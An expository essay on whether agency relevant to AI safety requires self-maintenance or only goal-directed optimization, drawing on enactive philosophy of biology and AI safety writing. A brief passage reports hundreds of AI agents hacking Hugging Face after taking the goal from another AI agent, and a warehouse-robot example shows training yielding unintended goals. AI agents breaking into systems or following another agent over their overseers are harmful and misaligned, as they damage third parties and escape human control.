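# Whether safety-relevant agency requires self-maintenance or only goal-directed optimization

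## Two answers to the question of what an agent is

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that only has things happen to it. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word but disagree about which things it applies to. Two examples illustrate most of the disagreement. A bacterium swimming towards sugar keeps itself alive but plans nothing, while a guided missile reaches its target and destroys itself on arrival.

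The bacterium moves by chemotaxis, the movement of a cell up or down a chemical gradient. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that a bacterium such as *E. coli* senses only a signal that changes with the concentration of sugar and with the turning of its flagella, the filaments that drive it. It has no notion of travelling through space. Yet swimming helps determine whether the bacterium survives, because sugar feeds the reactions that build and repair the cell, including the flagella.

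The missile is the opposite case. It tracks a target, corrects its course when the target swerves, and may well reach it despite wind and evasive manoeuvres. But it does not produce or repair any of its own parts. A factory built it, a crew maintained it, and hitting the target destroys it.

On the life-based criterion, a system is an agent only if it maintains itself and acts in ways that serve that maintenance. Some versions also require metabolism. On the outcome-based criterion, a system is an agent if it reliably brings about particular outcomes across varied circumstances, regardless of what keeps it running. A bacterium is the natural example for the life-based view, and a guided missile for the outcome-based one. The names of both criteria are just for convenience. People who think in terms of outcomes often avoid the word "agent" and talk about "optimizers" or "goal-directed systems".

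### What each tradition wanted the word for

The life-based criterion came out of an attempt to explain behaviour. By the 2000s many cognitive scientists were using "agent" for anything that behaves, partly to avoid arguments about "representation", "consciousness" and "mind". Barandiaran and his co-authors thought their colleagues were using the term too loosely to settle even simple cases, such as whether a small wheeled robot is an agent just because it can move around an arena, whether a bird is an agent while it glides on the wind, or whether the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease count as something the person does. They argued that existing definitions were little help because most relied on words like "perceiving", "acting" and "goal", which needed as much explanation as "agent" did.

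They wanted to explain what in a thing's own organization makes it the source of its behaviour, and makes some results successes and others failures *for it*, whatever an onlooker may think. A bacterium can fail to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. They traced that difference to the way living things produce and sustain themselves, but left room for agents that are not alive. Jaeger, a philosopher of biology at the University of Vienna, takes a stricter view in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that agency rests on an organism's ability to manufacture itself, and that "AI agent" is a misnomer.

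Writers on AI safety used the word "agent" for a different purpose, which was to identify machines that could do a great deal of damage, ideally before anyone built them. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, describes a class of systems that tend towards particular end states despite disturbances, and thinks the class deserves study because of its "potential to reshape the world". Flint keeps "agent" for a narrower group inside that class. Researchers at Dovetail work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and optimizers are. In *Defining optimization*, they attribute the danger of powerful AI to its ability to optimize its surroundings strongly. Agents seem especially dangerous to them because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, agents are "trying" to make the changes they make. The quotation marks are Dovetail's, and a good part of the dispute is about whether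 agents literally try to do anything.

The same idea appears in the standard argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022, published by AI Impacts) sets out that argument before looking for weaknesses in it. The first premise is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, with no mention of life or self-maintenance. The premise is also vaguer than it looks. One weakness Grace lists is that the goal-directedness that makes a system commercially valuable may not be the same as a zealous drive to control the universe.

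People who have to keep track of real products use a looser version. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, catalogued 67 AI systems in use at the end of 2024. They note that no definition of "AI agent" commands wide acceptance, decline to propose one, and look instead for some significant combination of four properties:

- the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do it;
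- its actions can affect the world with little or no human mediation;
- it behaves as if in pursuit of an objective;
- it can make plans and carry them out step by step.

The list does not include where the system's electricity comes from or who repairs it. The four properties clearly reflect the harms the index's makers have in mind. A chatbot usually does damage through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas a system with the four properties can break into a website itself.

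*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes agentic systems as able to operate independently in pursuit of a goal. Levine illustrates why the goal matters with a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb. The drone's beliefs matter too, because if its map mislabels a motorway as the customer's address, it will leave the pizza in traffic even though its goal is friendly. Levine's real-world example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hundreds of AI agents that took up the goal of hacking the site got it from another AI agent, not from a human.

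So the question in one tradition is what makes a thing's behaviour its own, and in the other it is what the thing is likely to do to others. There is no obvious reason why one property should answer both questions. Perhaps only things that maintain themselves can pursue anything persistently enough to be dangerous, but that is an empirical claim, which no definition can establish.

### Conditions, and definitions that fit a purpose

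A condition is *necessary* for something if the thing never occurs without it, and *sufficient* if its presence guarantees the thing. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary house fire but not sufficient, since it is also present in houses that aren't burning. Being a poodle is sufficient for being a dog but not necessary. Philosophers who define a term usually look for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so that the definition covers every true case and nothing else.

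Barandiaran and colleagues claim that three conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. A system must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, it must be an active source of its interactions with them, and those interactions must answer to norms of its own. Because all three conditions are necessary, a Parkinson's tremor is not an exercise of agency. The patient is an individual and the movement starts in the patient's body, but it follows no norm that the patient's own organization generates. Their support for sufficiency is weaker. They say they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and is not an agent, which is evidence only of what they can imagine. They also call the definition a proposal that later evidence may force them to revise.

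The life-based criterion gives a necessary condition for agency ("only if it maintains itself"), while the outcome-based criterion gives a sufficient one ("if it reliably brings about particular outcomes"). The two are compatible unless some system reliably brings about particular outcomes without maintaining itself. Much of the argument therefore depends on particular cases, and a device that destroys itself, like the missile, is an especially useful one.

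A definition can also be wrong for a particular purpose. Suppose an airport hires someone to keep animals out of jet engines, and she uses the zoologist's definition of "bird" to decide what to watch for. The definition is too narrow because it excludes bats, which can also fly into engines, and too broad because it includes ostriches, which pose no danger to aircraft in flight. It is still correct for the zoologist's purpose, which is to classify animals by descent.

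Critics object that the life-based criterion, when used to find systems that can do serious harm, excludes dangerous optimizers and includes bacteria. These two objections are independent, so a defender could rebut only one of them.

Definitions of agency have also been criticized as too broad. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that a system is an agent if it can perform actions without outside control, a definition that today's language models meet. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) suggests that this view "might be too liberal" because it blurs the line between an action and a mere event, such as between reaching for a bicycle on purpose and being blown into it by the wind. The objection is fair if the goal is to explain action, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict harm.

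### What "safety-relevant" means

The choice between the two answers therefore depends largely on the purpose, which here is safety. A property of a system is *safety-relevant* when knowing that the system has it helps to predict or prevent serious harm. This is a working definition, since the phrase has no settled technical meaning. Someone who cared mainly about whether machines can bear blame or suffer would have good reason to choose another test, and might get a different answer.

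Under this definition, a safety-relevant property need be neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. High blood pressure helps doctors predict and prevent strokes, although many people with high blood pressure never have one and some people with normal readings do. The property also doesn't have to show that a system is an agent in any deep sense. The contents of a drone's map are safety-relevant, but no one would call the map an agent.

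In another respect the definition is demanding, because a property is relevant only if knowing about it adds something. Suppose an engineer already knows what a system can do, what it is aiming at and who can switch it off. Learning whether the system maintains itself must then improve the forecast or suggest a precaution that nobody would otherwise have taken. Self-maintenance may meet this condition for some systems and not for others.

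### Six test cases

A criterion shows its character when it has to sort awkward examples, and these six will serve throughout:

- A ball rolling into a valley, which comes to rest at the bottom from wherever on the slopes it starts.
- A tree, which grows towards its full size and keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch.
- A bacterium, which swims up a gradient of sugar and feeds as it goes.
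- A guided missile, which follows a moving target and explodes on reaching it.
- A language-model agent carrying out a task, such as repairing faulty software, on servers that somebody else pays for.
- A language-model agent that must pay for its own running, and whose servers stop when its account is empty.

The ball and the tree come from Flint, and the bacterium is the usual example in the life-based literature. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It becomes a language-model agent when engineers add what Casper and colleagues call scaffolding, which is software that lets it store notes, make plans and use tools such as a web browser, so that it can work through a long job without a person prompting each step. The two language-model cases differ only in whether the system's continued running depends on what it does.

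It matters exactly what is being judged. Flint judges the ball and the valley together, so a ball on a flat floor would be a different case. The system is harder to identify for language models. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to tell whether "the system" is the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the underlying hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. In the two language-model cases, the candidate is the whole running arrangement of model, scaffolding and instructions, because that is what carries out the tasks and what an operator would have to stop.

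### Why the question matters in practice

The definition of "agent" matters for safety because some authors draw conclusions about risk from the claim that AI systems are not agents. Jaeger concludes that public discussion should focus on the dangers and opportunities of present-day "narrow" AI, meaning tools for limited tasks, and not on the "extremely unlikely prospect" of true artificial agency. *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023) goes further and puts the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero" so long as it lacks a body that sustains and replicates itself, because people can always switch it off. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) draws on an interview with Di Paolo, who wrote *Defining Agency* with two others, and concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live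 and then destroying people to avoid shutdown, unless someone tells them to.

Someone can deny that AI systems are agents without accepting that kind of reassurance. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that language models fail the life-based conditions for agency, but they also warn in the same paper that dismissing the models as mere statistical machinery ignores a real capacity and therefore a potential risk to society.

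## Agency as self-maintenance

The life-based conditions for agency come from an earlier attempt to define life. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things produce themselves, a property they named *autopoiesis*. As Tomczyk explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), an autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and separate it from its surroundings as a unit.

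A cell maintains itself through chemistry. Its reactions build enzymes, which speed up the reactions. They also build and repair a membrane, which keeps the enzymes and their raw materials from drifting too far apart to react. A car factory also contains a network of processes, but those processes make cars, and other firms build and repair the factory.

Philosophers of biology call this mutual dependence *organizational closure*. Each part of the system depends on other parts and helps to maintain some of them, so the dependence forms a loop. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, illustrate it with the lungs, which take in oxygen, and the heart, which pumps it to every cell in the body, including those of the lungs and heart. An organism with organizational closure still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and would soon die if it stopped.

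An organism that stopped maintaining itself would die because its parts decay. Proteins break down, membranes leak, and each process in the network would stop if the others no longer supported it. This condition is called *precariousness*. A stone doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a living thing's identity over time is not assured by "mere inertial persistence of a substance" and depends on something the organism has to do. The organism can fail to do it, and the life-based account derives its notions of success and failure from this possibility.

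### Why self-production was not enough

Candle flames and hurricanes also persist through continuous activity and exchange with their surroundings, but as Tomczyk remarks, nobody would call them agents, so something else must distinguish the bacterium from them.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in the concept of autopoiesis, which is all or nothing because a system either produces itself or it doesn't. A cell in a pond whose saltiness never changes could go on producing itself with no means of detecting or correcting a disturbance. If the pond began to dry out, the cell would carry on as before until the salt killed it. It would have been fully autopoietic until it died, so the definition gives no sense in which things were getting worse *for the cell*.

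Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect a drift towards breakdown and counter it before the breakdown happens. Unlike autopoiesis, adaptivity comes in degrees. A second cell in the same pond might respond to the rising salt by swimming to deeper water, and a third might do so sooner. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Di Paolo divides an adaptive action into phases. The system senses a negative tendency, a corrective mechanism starts, the tendency reverses, and the mechanism switches off. A candle flame is not adaptive, because it has no mechanism that starts when wax or oxygen runs low.

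Adaptivity also gives a system's surroundings a meaning they would otherwise lack, which is known in the literature as *sense-making*. For example, sucrose is food only to something with the right metabolism, such as a bacterium that can move to where there is more of it, and nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food on its own.

### The three conditions in detail

Di Paolo and his co-authors built these ideas into the three conditions of the 2009 paper, beginning with individuality.

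Individuality requires a system to define its own boundary, as an organism does by building and repairing it. Anyone can group a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer together and call them a workplace, but nothing about those objects makes them one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues don't think physical forces are enough either. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers still decide by convention what belongs to it. The parts of a clock interlock, but they form a clock because people use them to tell the time.

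They support this with a regress argument. If an agent is an individual only because an observer picks it out, then something has to make the observer an individual, and so on without end. The argument shows that some individuals must define themselves. They need it to show that every agent must, but a self-defining human could end the regress by picking out a robot.

The condition that an agent be the source of its interactions, which the paper calls *interactional asymmetry*, was harder to formulate. One proposal is that the agent supplies the energy, as a bacterium does when it swims but not when a current carries it along. But the wind supplies nearly all the energy for a gliding bird, which steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding is surely something the bird does. Another proposal is to measure influence statistically, by checking whether changes inside the system regularly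 precede changes outside it. The paper's counterexample is two people in mid-air, one who fell off a cliff and one who dived. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the measurements would look practically the same except for a split second at the edge.

The authors' own solution concerns who sets the terms of the interaction. They express it in three equations:

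- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each state changes at a rate that depends on both, so neither side has a special role. Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact, such as whether there is ground underfoot, and p is a part of those conditions that the agent can alter. Only the last equation is asymmetric, because in it the agent's state changes p for a limited period T.

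The diver standing on the cliff interacts with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements changes that condition, and the first two equations then operate under the conditions of free fall. Someone who slips also ends up in free fall, but not through such a sequence of movements. The same leap in the middle of a field would have produced only a hop, so what an agent does depends on its circumstances as well as its muscles. An agent doesn't have to set the conditions of its interaction all the time, as long as it does so systematically and repeatedly.

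Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that whoever builds the model often decides whether to treat a quantity as a parameter, like p, or as a variable in the system's state. They wanted their account to identify agents without an observer's help, but it still relies on an observer at this step.

The last condition, *normativity*, requires an agent to change the terms of an interaction to meet some standard. That standard must be an intrinsic norm, meaning one that comes from the system's own organization. An engineer who judges that a robot vacuum cleaner has done a good job is applying her own standard, and on this view the robot has none. Intrinsic norms can still start outside the individual. A child learns table manners from other people but internalizes them, and keeping or breaking them then affects her. On this view, norms also need no direct link to survival. Showing that only self-maintaining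 systems can have norms of their own takes a further argument.

### Five cases

The paper applies the conditions to five kinds of interaction:

| Case | An individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
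| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails on individuality because its container sets its limits, and the other conditions can apply only to an individual. Osmosis and the kitten both fail on interactional asymmetry. Osmosis may balance the concentration of sugar in a way that suits the cell, but ordinary physics produces that balance. The kitten needs to keep its body at a certain temperature, and being warmed meets that need, but its mother does the warming. A patient on the operating table fails for the same reason as the kitten. The tremor is the only example that fails on normativity alone.

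No row in the table describes something that actively pursues a norm without being an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that no such thing can exist, since they treat individuality as a precondition for the rest. The table also contains no machines, so it doesn't settle the question about the small wheeled robot. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to answering it in their conclusions, where they advise researchers not to treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside. Their example is optimizing an externally fixed function, which much of machine learning does.

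### The definition, clause by clause

The three conditions can be used as a checklist, but they don't describe what sort of system would meet them. The authors therefore added a definition in terms of organization. On this definition, a system S is an agent *for a particular coupling* C with an environment E if and only if both numbered clauses hold. (A coupling is a way in which the two affect each other.)

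1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - S is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down in isolation.
   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively.
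   - To modulate C is to alter the constraints that determine the coupling, where the alteration depends on S.
   - The modulation is adaptive if the change in C contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up S.

The opening sub-clause contains both closure and precariousness, and it gives a rule for drawing the system's boundary. A process belongs to the system if it supports the network and also depends on it. A plant needs sunlight to live, but the sun would shine without the plant, so sunlight is not part of the system. The system's norms come from the same sub-clause, because a network that has to sustain itself under certain conditions can fail to do so.

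The phrase "for a particular coupling" means that a system is an agent only in particular interactions with its environment. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent when she walks to the shop but not when her hand trembles. The words "some of the processes" allow an action to count even if it doesn't benefit the whole organism.

Taken literally, the last sub-clause is weaker than Di Paolo's adaptivity, because the change must help to maintain the system but the system need not detect any threat. The surrounding discussion adds that actions must compensate for a deviation from a norm, and that the system as a whole must do the compensating. A built-in controller that followed a fixed rule regardless of the system's state would not qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues put this last requirement in a footnote, describe it as implicit in the definition, and concede that it is hard to spell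 out fully.

### A cell that pumps ions

The paper's simplest example of regulation comes from two philosophers of biology, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno. Ions, which are charged particles such as those of sodium, leak into a cell through its membrane. If they build up, water follows, and a cell without a rigid wall can swell until it bursts. Many cells prevent this with pumps, proteins in the membrane that use the cell's energy to push ions out against their natural flow.

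The pumps are part of the system. Metabolism builds and powers them, they maintain the internal concentrations that metabolism needs, and a pump cut off from the cell would stop for lack of fuel and eventually fall apart. The fluid around the cell is the environment. It affects the cell, and the pumping changes it slightly, but it would exist without the cell. The cell also depends on keeping its internal concentrations within limits set by its own chemistry, and the saltiness of the fluid affects whether it can do so. Together, these facts satisfy the first clause.

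For the second, the relevant coupling is the flow of ions across the membrane. The cell changes this coupling by regulating what crosses the membrane, which keeps it from bursting, so it is an agent with respect to its ions. It is not an agent with respect to passive osmosis, because it does not change that coupling.

If the pumps instead ran at a constant rate whatever the concentration inside, they would still help keep the cell alive, but it's unclear whether the cell would be regulating anything. The paper leaves a similar question open about reflexes, which can be useful to an animal even when the mechanism behind them works independently of the rest of its body.

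### Whether an agent has to be alive

All the examples that pass the test so far are living things, and many philosophers of biology conclude that agents have to be alive. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno described minimal autonomous agents as chemical systems that constrain their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. Moreno later developed a theory of biological autonomy with the philosopher Matteo Mossio. In that theory, agency is the outward-facing part of organizational closure, which consists of whatever an organism does to its surroundings that helps maintain the organism. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, a plant bending towards the light and a rabbit looking for food are all agents in this sense. Under the theory, any system that has closure and can adapt how it interacts with its surroundings is thereby a living system, so an adaptive agent has to be alive.

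Soto and Sonnenschein hold that only cells can express minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which can't act without a host cell, and ecosystems, which contain agents but are not agents themselves. They also argue that an organism's functions can't be separated from the particular molecules that carry them out, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough to drive a nail. They infer that agency probably can't be separated from those molecules either, and that machines are unlikely to develop it. But all known life shares much the same chemistry, so we can't determine from biology alone whether a different chemistry, or something other than chemistry, would also suffice.

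Soto and Sonnenschein cite the 2009 paper for the idea of a system that does something by itself according to its own norms. The paper uses that phrase only as a preliminary description, and it rejects the restriction of agency to living things. Under its definition, life isn't necessary for agency, but it is sufficient, at least where staying alive requires the organism to regulate its interactions. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions or bodily organs, but they could also be large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits.

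Varela had already allowed for this in 1979, when he proposed "autonomy" as a generalization of autopoiesis that could apply outside biology. Tomczyk uses this broader scope to argue that some groups of people can be agents, and so can a person combined with a device she uses to think, although neither combination is a living thing. We can learn little about purely artificial systems from these cases, however, because, as Tomczyk acknowledges, each combination meets the conditions through its living members.

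### Habits that keep themselves going

A better test would be a self-sustaining pattern without metabolism. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a computer simulation of one such pattern, a habit, and compares it to a trail across a field. People who walk there wear down the grass, and the bare ground attracts more walkers, who keep the grass from growing back. The trail lasts only as long as people use it.

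In the simulation, the grass corresponds to an *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium*, a controller that records how a robot has behaved and steers it towards behaving that way again. The values of the robot's sensors and motors at any moment define a point in a space with one dimension for each sensor and each motor, so a robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space. As the robot moves about, the controller stores records. Each contains a point in the space, the direction and speed at which the robot's state was changing there, and a weight that helps determine the record's influence. When the robot comes back to a familiar point, the records make it do something similar to what it did before. The more often and the more recently it has performed a pattern, the more likely it is to repeat it.

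Egbert and Barandiaran found that under certain conditions the robot settled into self-maintaining patterns, each of which depended on the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings together. *Defining Agency* allows for agents of this kind, and its clauses might apply here. The habit would be the individual, and the robot would be more like its environment. Repeating the behaviour sustains the records, the records produce the behaviour, and a habit that the robot stopped performing would fade. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the role of habits in behaviour to that of the autopoietic cell in biology.

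The second clause is harder to satisfy, because the habit would have to adjust the robot's interactions with the world in ways that help the habit persist. Some structures in simulations of this type arguably do so when their surroundings change. There are two forms of chemotaxis, and in only one does the state of the bacterium's metabolism influence its swimming. A habit that responded to its own decline would resemble this metabolism-based form, and would have a better claim to be an agent than one that didn't.

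A sceptic can object that the tendency to repeat didn't arise by itself, since Egbert and Barandiaran designed the controller to reinforce whatever the robot did. They also call the model experimental and preliminary. But they did not specify which patterns would form, and bacteria also depend on chemical laws they did not create. The simulation makes it plausible that self-maintenance can occur without metabolism. Whether that is enough for agency depends on whether one accepts the 2009 definition. Soto and Sonnenschein require particular materials, which would exclude the robot's habits.

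The two versions of the life-based criterion therefore apply differently to computer programs. Under the metabolic version, a program that makes no part of its own physical basis is not an agent, however capable it is. Under the substrate-neutral version, it could qualify by sustaining some pattern of activity that would otherwise die out, even if somebody else supplied the electricity. Such a program's norms would concern the survival of the pattern, which can diverge from the survival of the machine, much as a smoking habit can sustain itself for decades while it damages the smoker's lungs.

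## Whether only a self-maintaining system can have goals of its own

The 2009 definition ties an agent's norms to its upkeep, but a definition cannot show that norms have no other source. Defenders of the life-based criterion need an argument for that. Reconstructed from their writings, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts by norms that it can meet or fail to meet.
2. Those norms must belong to the system itself. An observer or designer cannot lend them to it.
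3. Only a system whose existence depends on what it does generates norms that belong to it.
4. Therefore only self-maintaining systems are agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple agents, since both words refer to a condition that some process has to achieve. So if the argument is sound, neither a guided missile nor a language-model agent repairing software on somebody else's servers has goals of its own.

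The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises as they stand. A television series lasts only as long as enough people watch it, but it doesn't write or film itself. Similarly, the language-model agent that has to pay for its servers depends on its own activity to keep running, even if it never repairs any of its parts. Defenders can close this gap by reading the third premise strictly, as requiring that the system's activity rebuild the system. The larger dispute is over whether that premise is true.

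### Borrowed identity and borrowed norms

In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas writes that people give an artifact its identity, which lasts only as long as they keep up the memory and tradition behind it. A living thing, in his view, has an identity of its own, and it goes on separating itself from its surroundings whether or not anyone notices.

The regress argument of the 2009 paper relies on this contrast. It holds that whoever gives something an identity must already have one. Similar reasoning applies to norms. A stopped clock has failed only by the standards of people who want to know the time. If their standards also came from someone else, that person's standards would need a source too, and the chain has to end with someone whose standards are their own. This shows that some norms don't derive from anyone else's, but not that only self-maintenance can produce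 them.

Jonas looked to self-maintenance as a source of goals because an organism's existence is precarious. He writes of metabolism that "to be is its intrinsic goal". Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that, whatever an organism is doing, there is something it *ought* to be doing to continue existing.

The life-based argument goes further than Immanuel Kant did, because it needs the purposes to be in the organism. Moss (2024), in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, traces much of the current debate to Kant, who held that in an organism every part is both an end and a means. Kant thought that biologists had to judge organisms to be purposive, but he attributed this to the limits of human understanding and treated it as a rule for conducting research.

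The philosopher Samir Okasha looked for a concept of agency that would single out organisms, and found that none of four candidates did. He thought they failed because they left out autonomy, which he saw as what intuitively sets organisms apart from other flexible, goal-directed systems. Moss also asks whether this reasoning is circular, since anyone who starts by looking for what is special about organisms will find that agency is special to organisms.

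The same suspicion applies to the requirement that a system's norms be its own. If "its own" just means "arising from self-production", the third premise is true by definition and we learn nothing about machines from it. A fairer reading is that a norm belongs to a system if it holds regardless of what any observer or designer thinks or wants. But at least two other theories also account for norms of this kind, and neither requires the individual to maintain itself.

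### Norms from a history of selection

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander ground norms in natural selection. On their *selected-effects* theories, a trait's function is the effect that explains why past selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts left descendants. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed, even if it still thumps. This is true whether or not anyone observes the heart, since selection was at work long before there were observers.

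On this view, the standard comes from what ancestors did and need not involve the individual's survival. A part that meets the standard often also helps keep the individual alive, as the heart does. But a female mammal's milk glands have the function of feeding her young, even though they use a good deal of her energy and do nothing to keep her alive.

Defenders of the life-based criterion object that a creature's norms should depend on how it is organized now, not on its ancestry. If molecules came together by chance to form a perfect copy of a bacterium, the copy would have no ancestors and therefore no selected functions. But it would still starve without sugar, and swimming towards sugar would still save it. If starving is bad for the copy, selection can't be the only source of norms.

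Selected-effects theorists can accept the odd conclusion that nothing is going badly for it. Even if they are wrong to do so, the example helps the life-based argument less than it seems to, because it would show only that self-maintenance is sufficient to generate norms, and the third premise is that self-maintenance is necessary.

### Norms from learning

Learning offers another source of goals, and it is more troublesome for the life-based argument because machines learn too. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), the philosopher Fred Dretske asked what makes a movement something a creature does for reasons of its own. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. The strip controls the furnace because an engineer wired it that way. Plants also have internal states that trigger useful changes, such as flowering at the right time of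 year, but those states trigger the changes because of natural selection.

Suppose a bird eats a poisonous butterfly, vomits, and leaves similar butterflies alone from then on. Its visual system could already recognise the wing pattern, but the experience gave that recognition a new function, which is to stop the bird from pecking. Dretske thought that in such cases what an internal state indicates helps explain what this particular animal does, so the behaviour is the animal's own in a way that the thermostat's is not.

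Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI, applied this to trained machines in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He considered two common methods, *supervised learning*, in which a system learns from examples with the right answers attached, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries out actions and learns to act in ways that bring more of a numerical reward. Butlin argued that both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria, since both learn to respond selectively to what they receive. But he counted only the reinforcement learners as agents, because they learn to use the effects of one output to improve their position later. A chess program does this when it gives up a knight to win ten moves later, whereas a program that labels photographs can't use one label to help it with the next.

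Neither Dretske's account nor Butlin's includes a condition on where a system gets its power. If either is right, a machine can have goals of its own without maintaining itself.

### Whether a loss function stays outside the system

Defenders of the life-based view usually reply that engineers choose what the machine learns to do. They write a *loss function*, a formula that scores how far the machine's outputs are from the ones they want, or a reward function, which does a similar job in reinforcement learning. Training then adjusts the machine to improve its score. On this view, the standard of success that the engineers set at the start remains theirs after training.

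Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, largely agree with this complaint in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (*Enactive* refers to the tradition in cognitive science to which Di Paolo and Barandiaran belong.) They distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from where the criteria come from. In supervised learning, the system doesn't evaluate its behaviour, because people supply the labels. A controller that steers towards a set target, such as a missile's guidance system, can measure at every moment how far off it is. A reinforcement learner can also assess an action by where it eventually led. But in all these cases somebody else sets the criteria.

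Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence with *intrinsic motivation*, in which a program generates its own reward, for example when it gets better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as progress but conclude that norms arising from an artificial agent's own organization remain "unrealized". A programmer still wrote the formula for the reward. Soto and Sonnenschein go further and hold that machines that appear to express agency reflect the agency of the people who made them.

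The criteria a trained machine is judged by come from outside it, but so do a child's table manners, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as her own once keeping or breaking them affects her. So their objection should be that failure doesn't affect the machine itself. This objection is fairly convincing for a finished model whose internal settings no longer change. It is more doubtful during training, because patterns of behaviour that score badly tend to disappear. A defender of the objection would have to add that the training procedure, not the patterns themselves, keeps the successful patterns going.

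A further difficulty is that training can produce behavior the designers didn't intend. Suppose engineers reward a warehouse robot for taking parcels to the loading bay, which happens to be the brightest spot in the building. The robot may learn to head for bright light. In a different warehouse, it would then carry its parcels past the loading bay to a sunny window, finding its way round obstacles. The engineers didn't want this, and their reward function didn't mention light, so it would be strange to call reaching the window *their* goal. The life-based theorist can answer that it is nobody's goal, and that "heading for the light" is only an onlooker's description. But this answer doesn't rely on the loss function being external. It assumes that only self-maintenance generates goals, which is the claim in dispute.

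Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, offer a different reason to deny that programs have norms. They argue that computation is always partly a matter of interpretation, because the physical facts don't settle which states of a machine count as which symbols, or where the computer ends and its surroundings begin. If so, a program has only the significance people give it. Their main subject is consciousness, however, and they leave open whether an artificial system with the right physical organization could be conscious. The argument also applies to the program more than to the machine, since how people interpret the warehouse robot's voltages doesn't affect whether it reaches the window.

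### Goals that go against survival

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of her abdomen, killing her. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die soon afterwards. If norms come from the need to stay in existence, these animals seem to be failing badly when they do what they are best equipped to do. The bee is also hard to fit under the 2009 definition, which requires an adaptive change to help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent, because all of those processes soon stop after a fatal sting.

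One reply is that the colony is the agent when a bee stings. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, defend a rival theory of agency, but they too suggest that for many behaviours an insect colony may be the agent and a single ant mainly a part of it. Stinging does help to maintain the colony, but this reply doesn't cover salmon, which have no colony. A defender could treat the whole lineage as the self-maintaining system, with each generation as a stage in maintaining it, but then the salmon would not be the agent of its own journey upriver. The selected-effects theory explains both behaviours more simply. Bees that stung protected relatives that carried many of the same genes, and salmon that put everything into spawning left more offspring.

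People more openly pursue goals that conflict with survival. A hunger striker knows she will die if she continues. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they don't tie every norm directly to survival. They also expect most natural agents to involve several overlapping kinds of autonomy, such as metabolic, immune, neural and social. So the hunger striker might be preserving herself as a political activist at the expense of herself as an organism. That is a reasonable description of someone who says she couldn't live with herself if she gave in, but it is strained when applied to a father who pushes his child out of the path of a car, because he isn't obviously preserving anything about himself.

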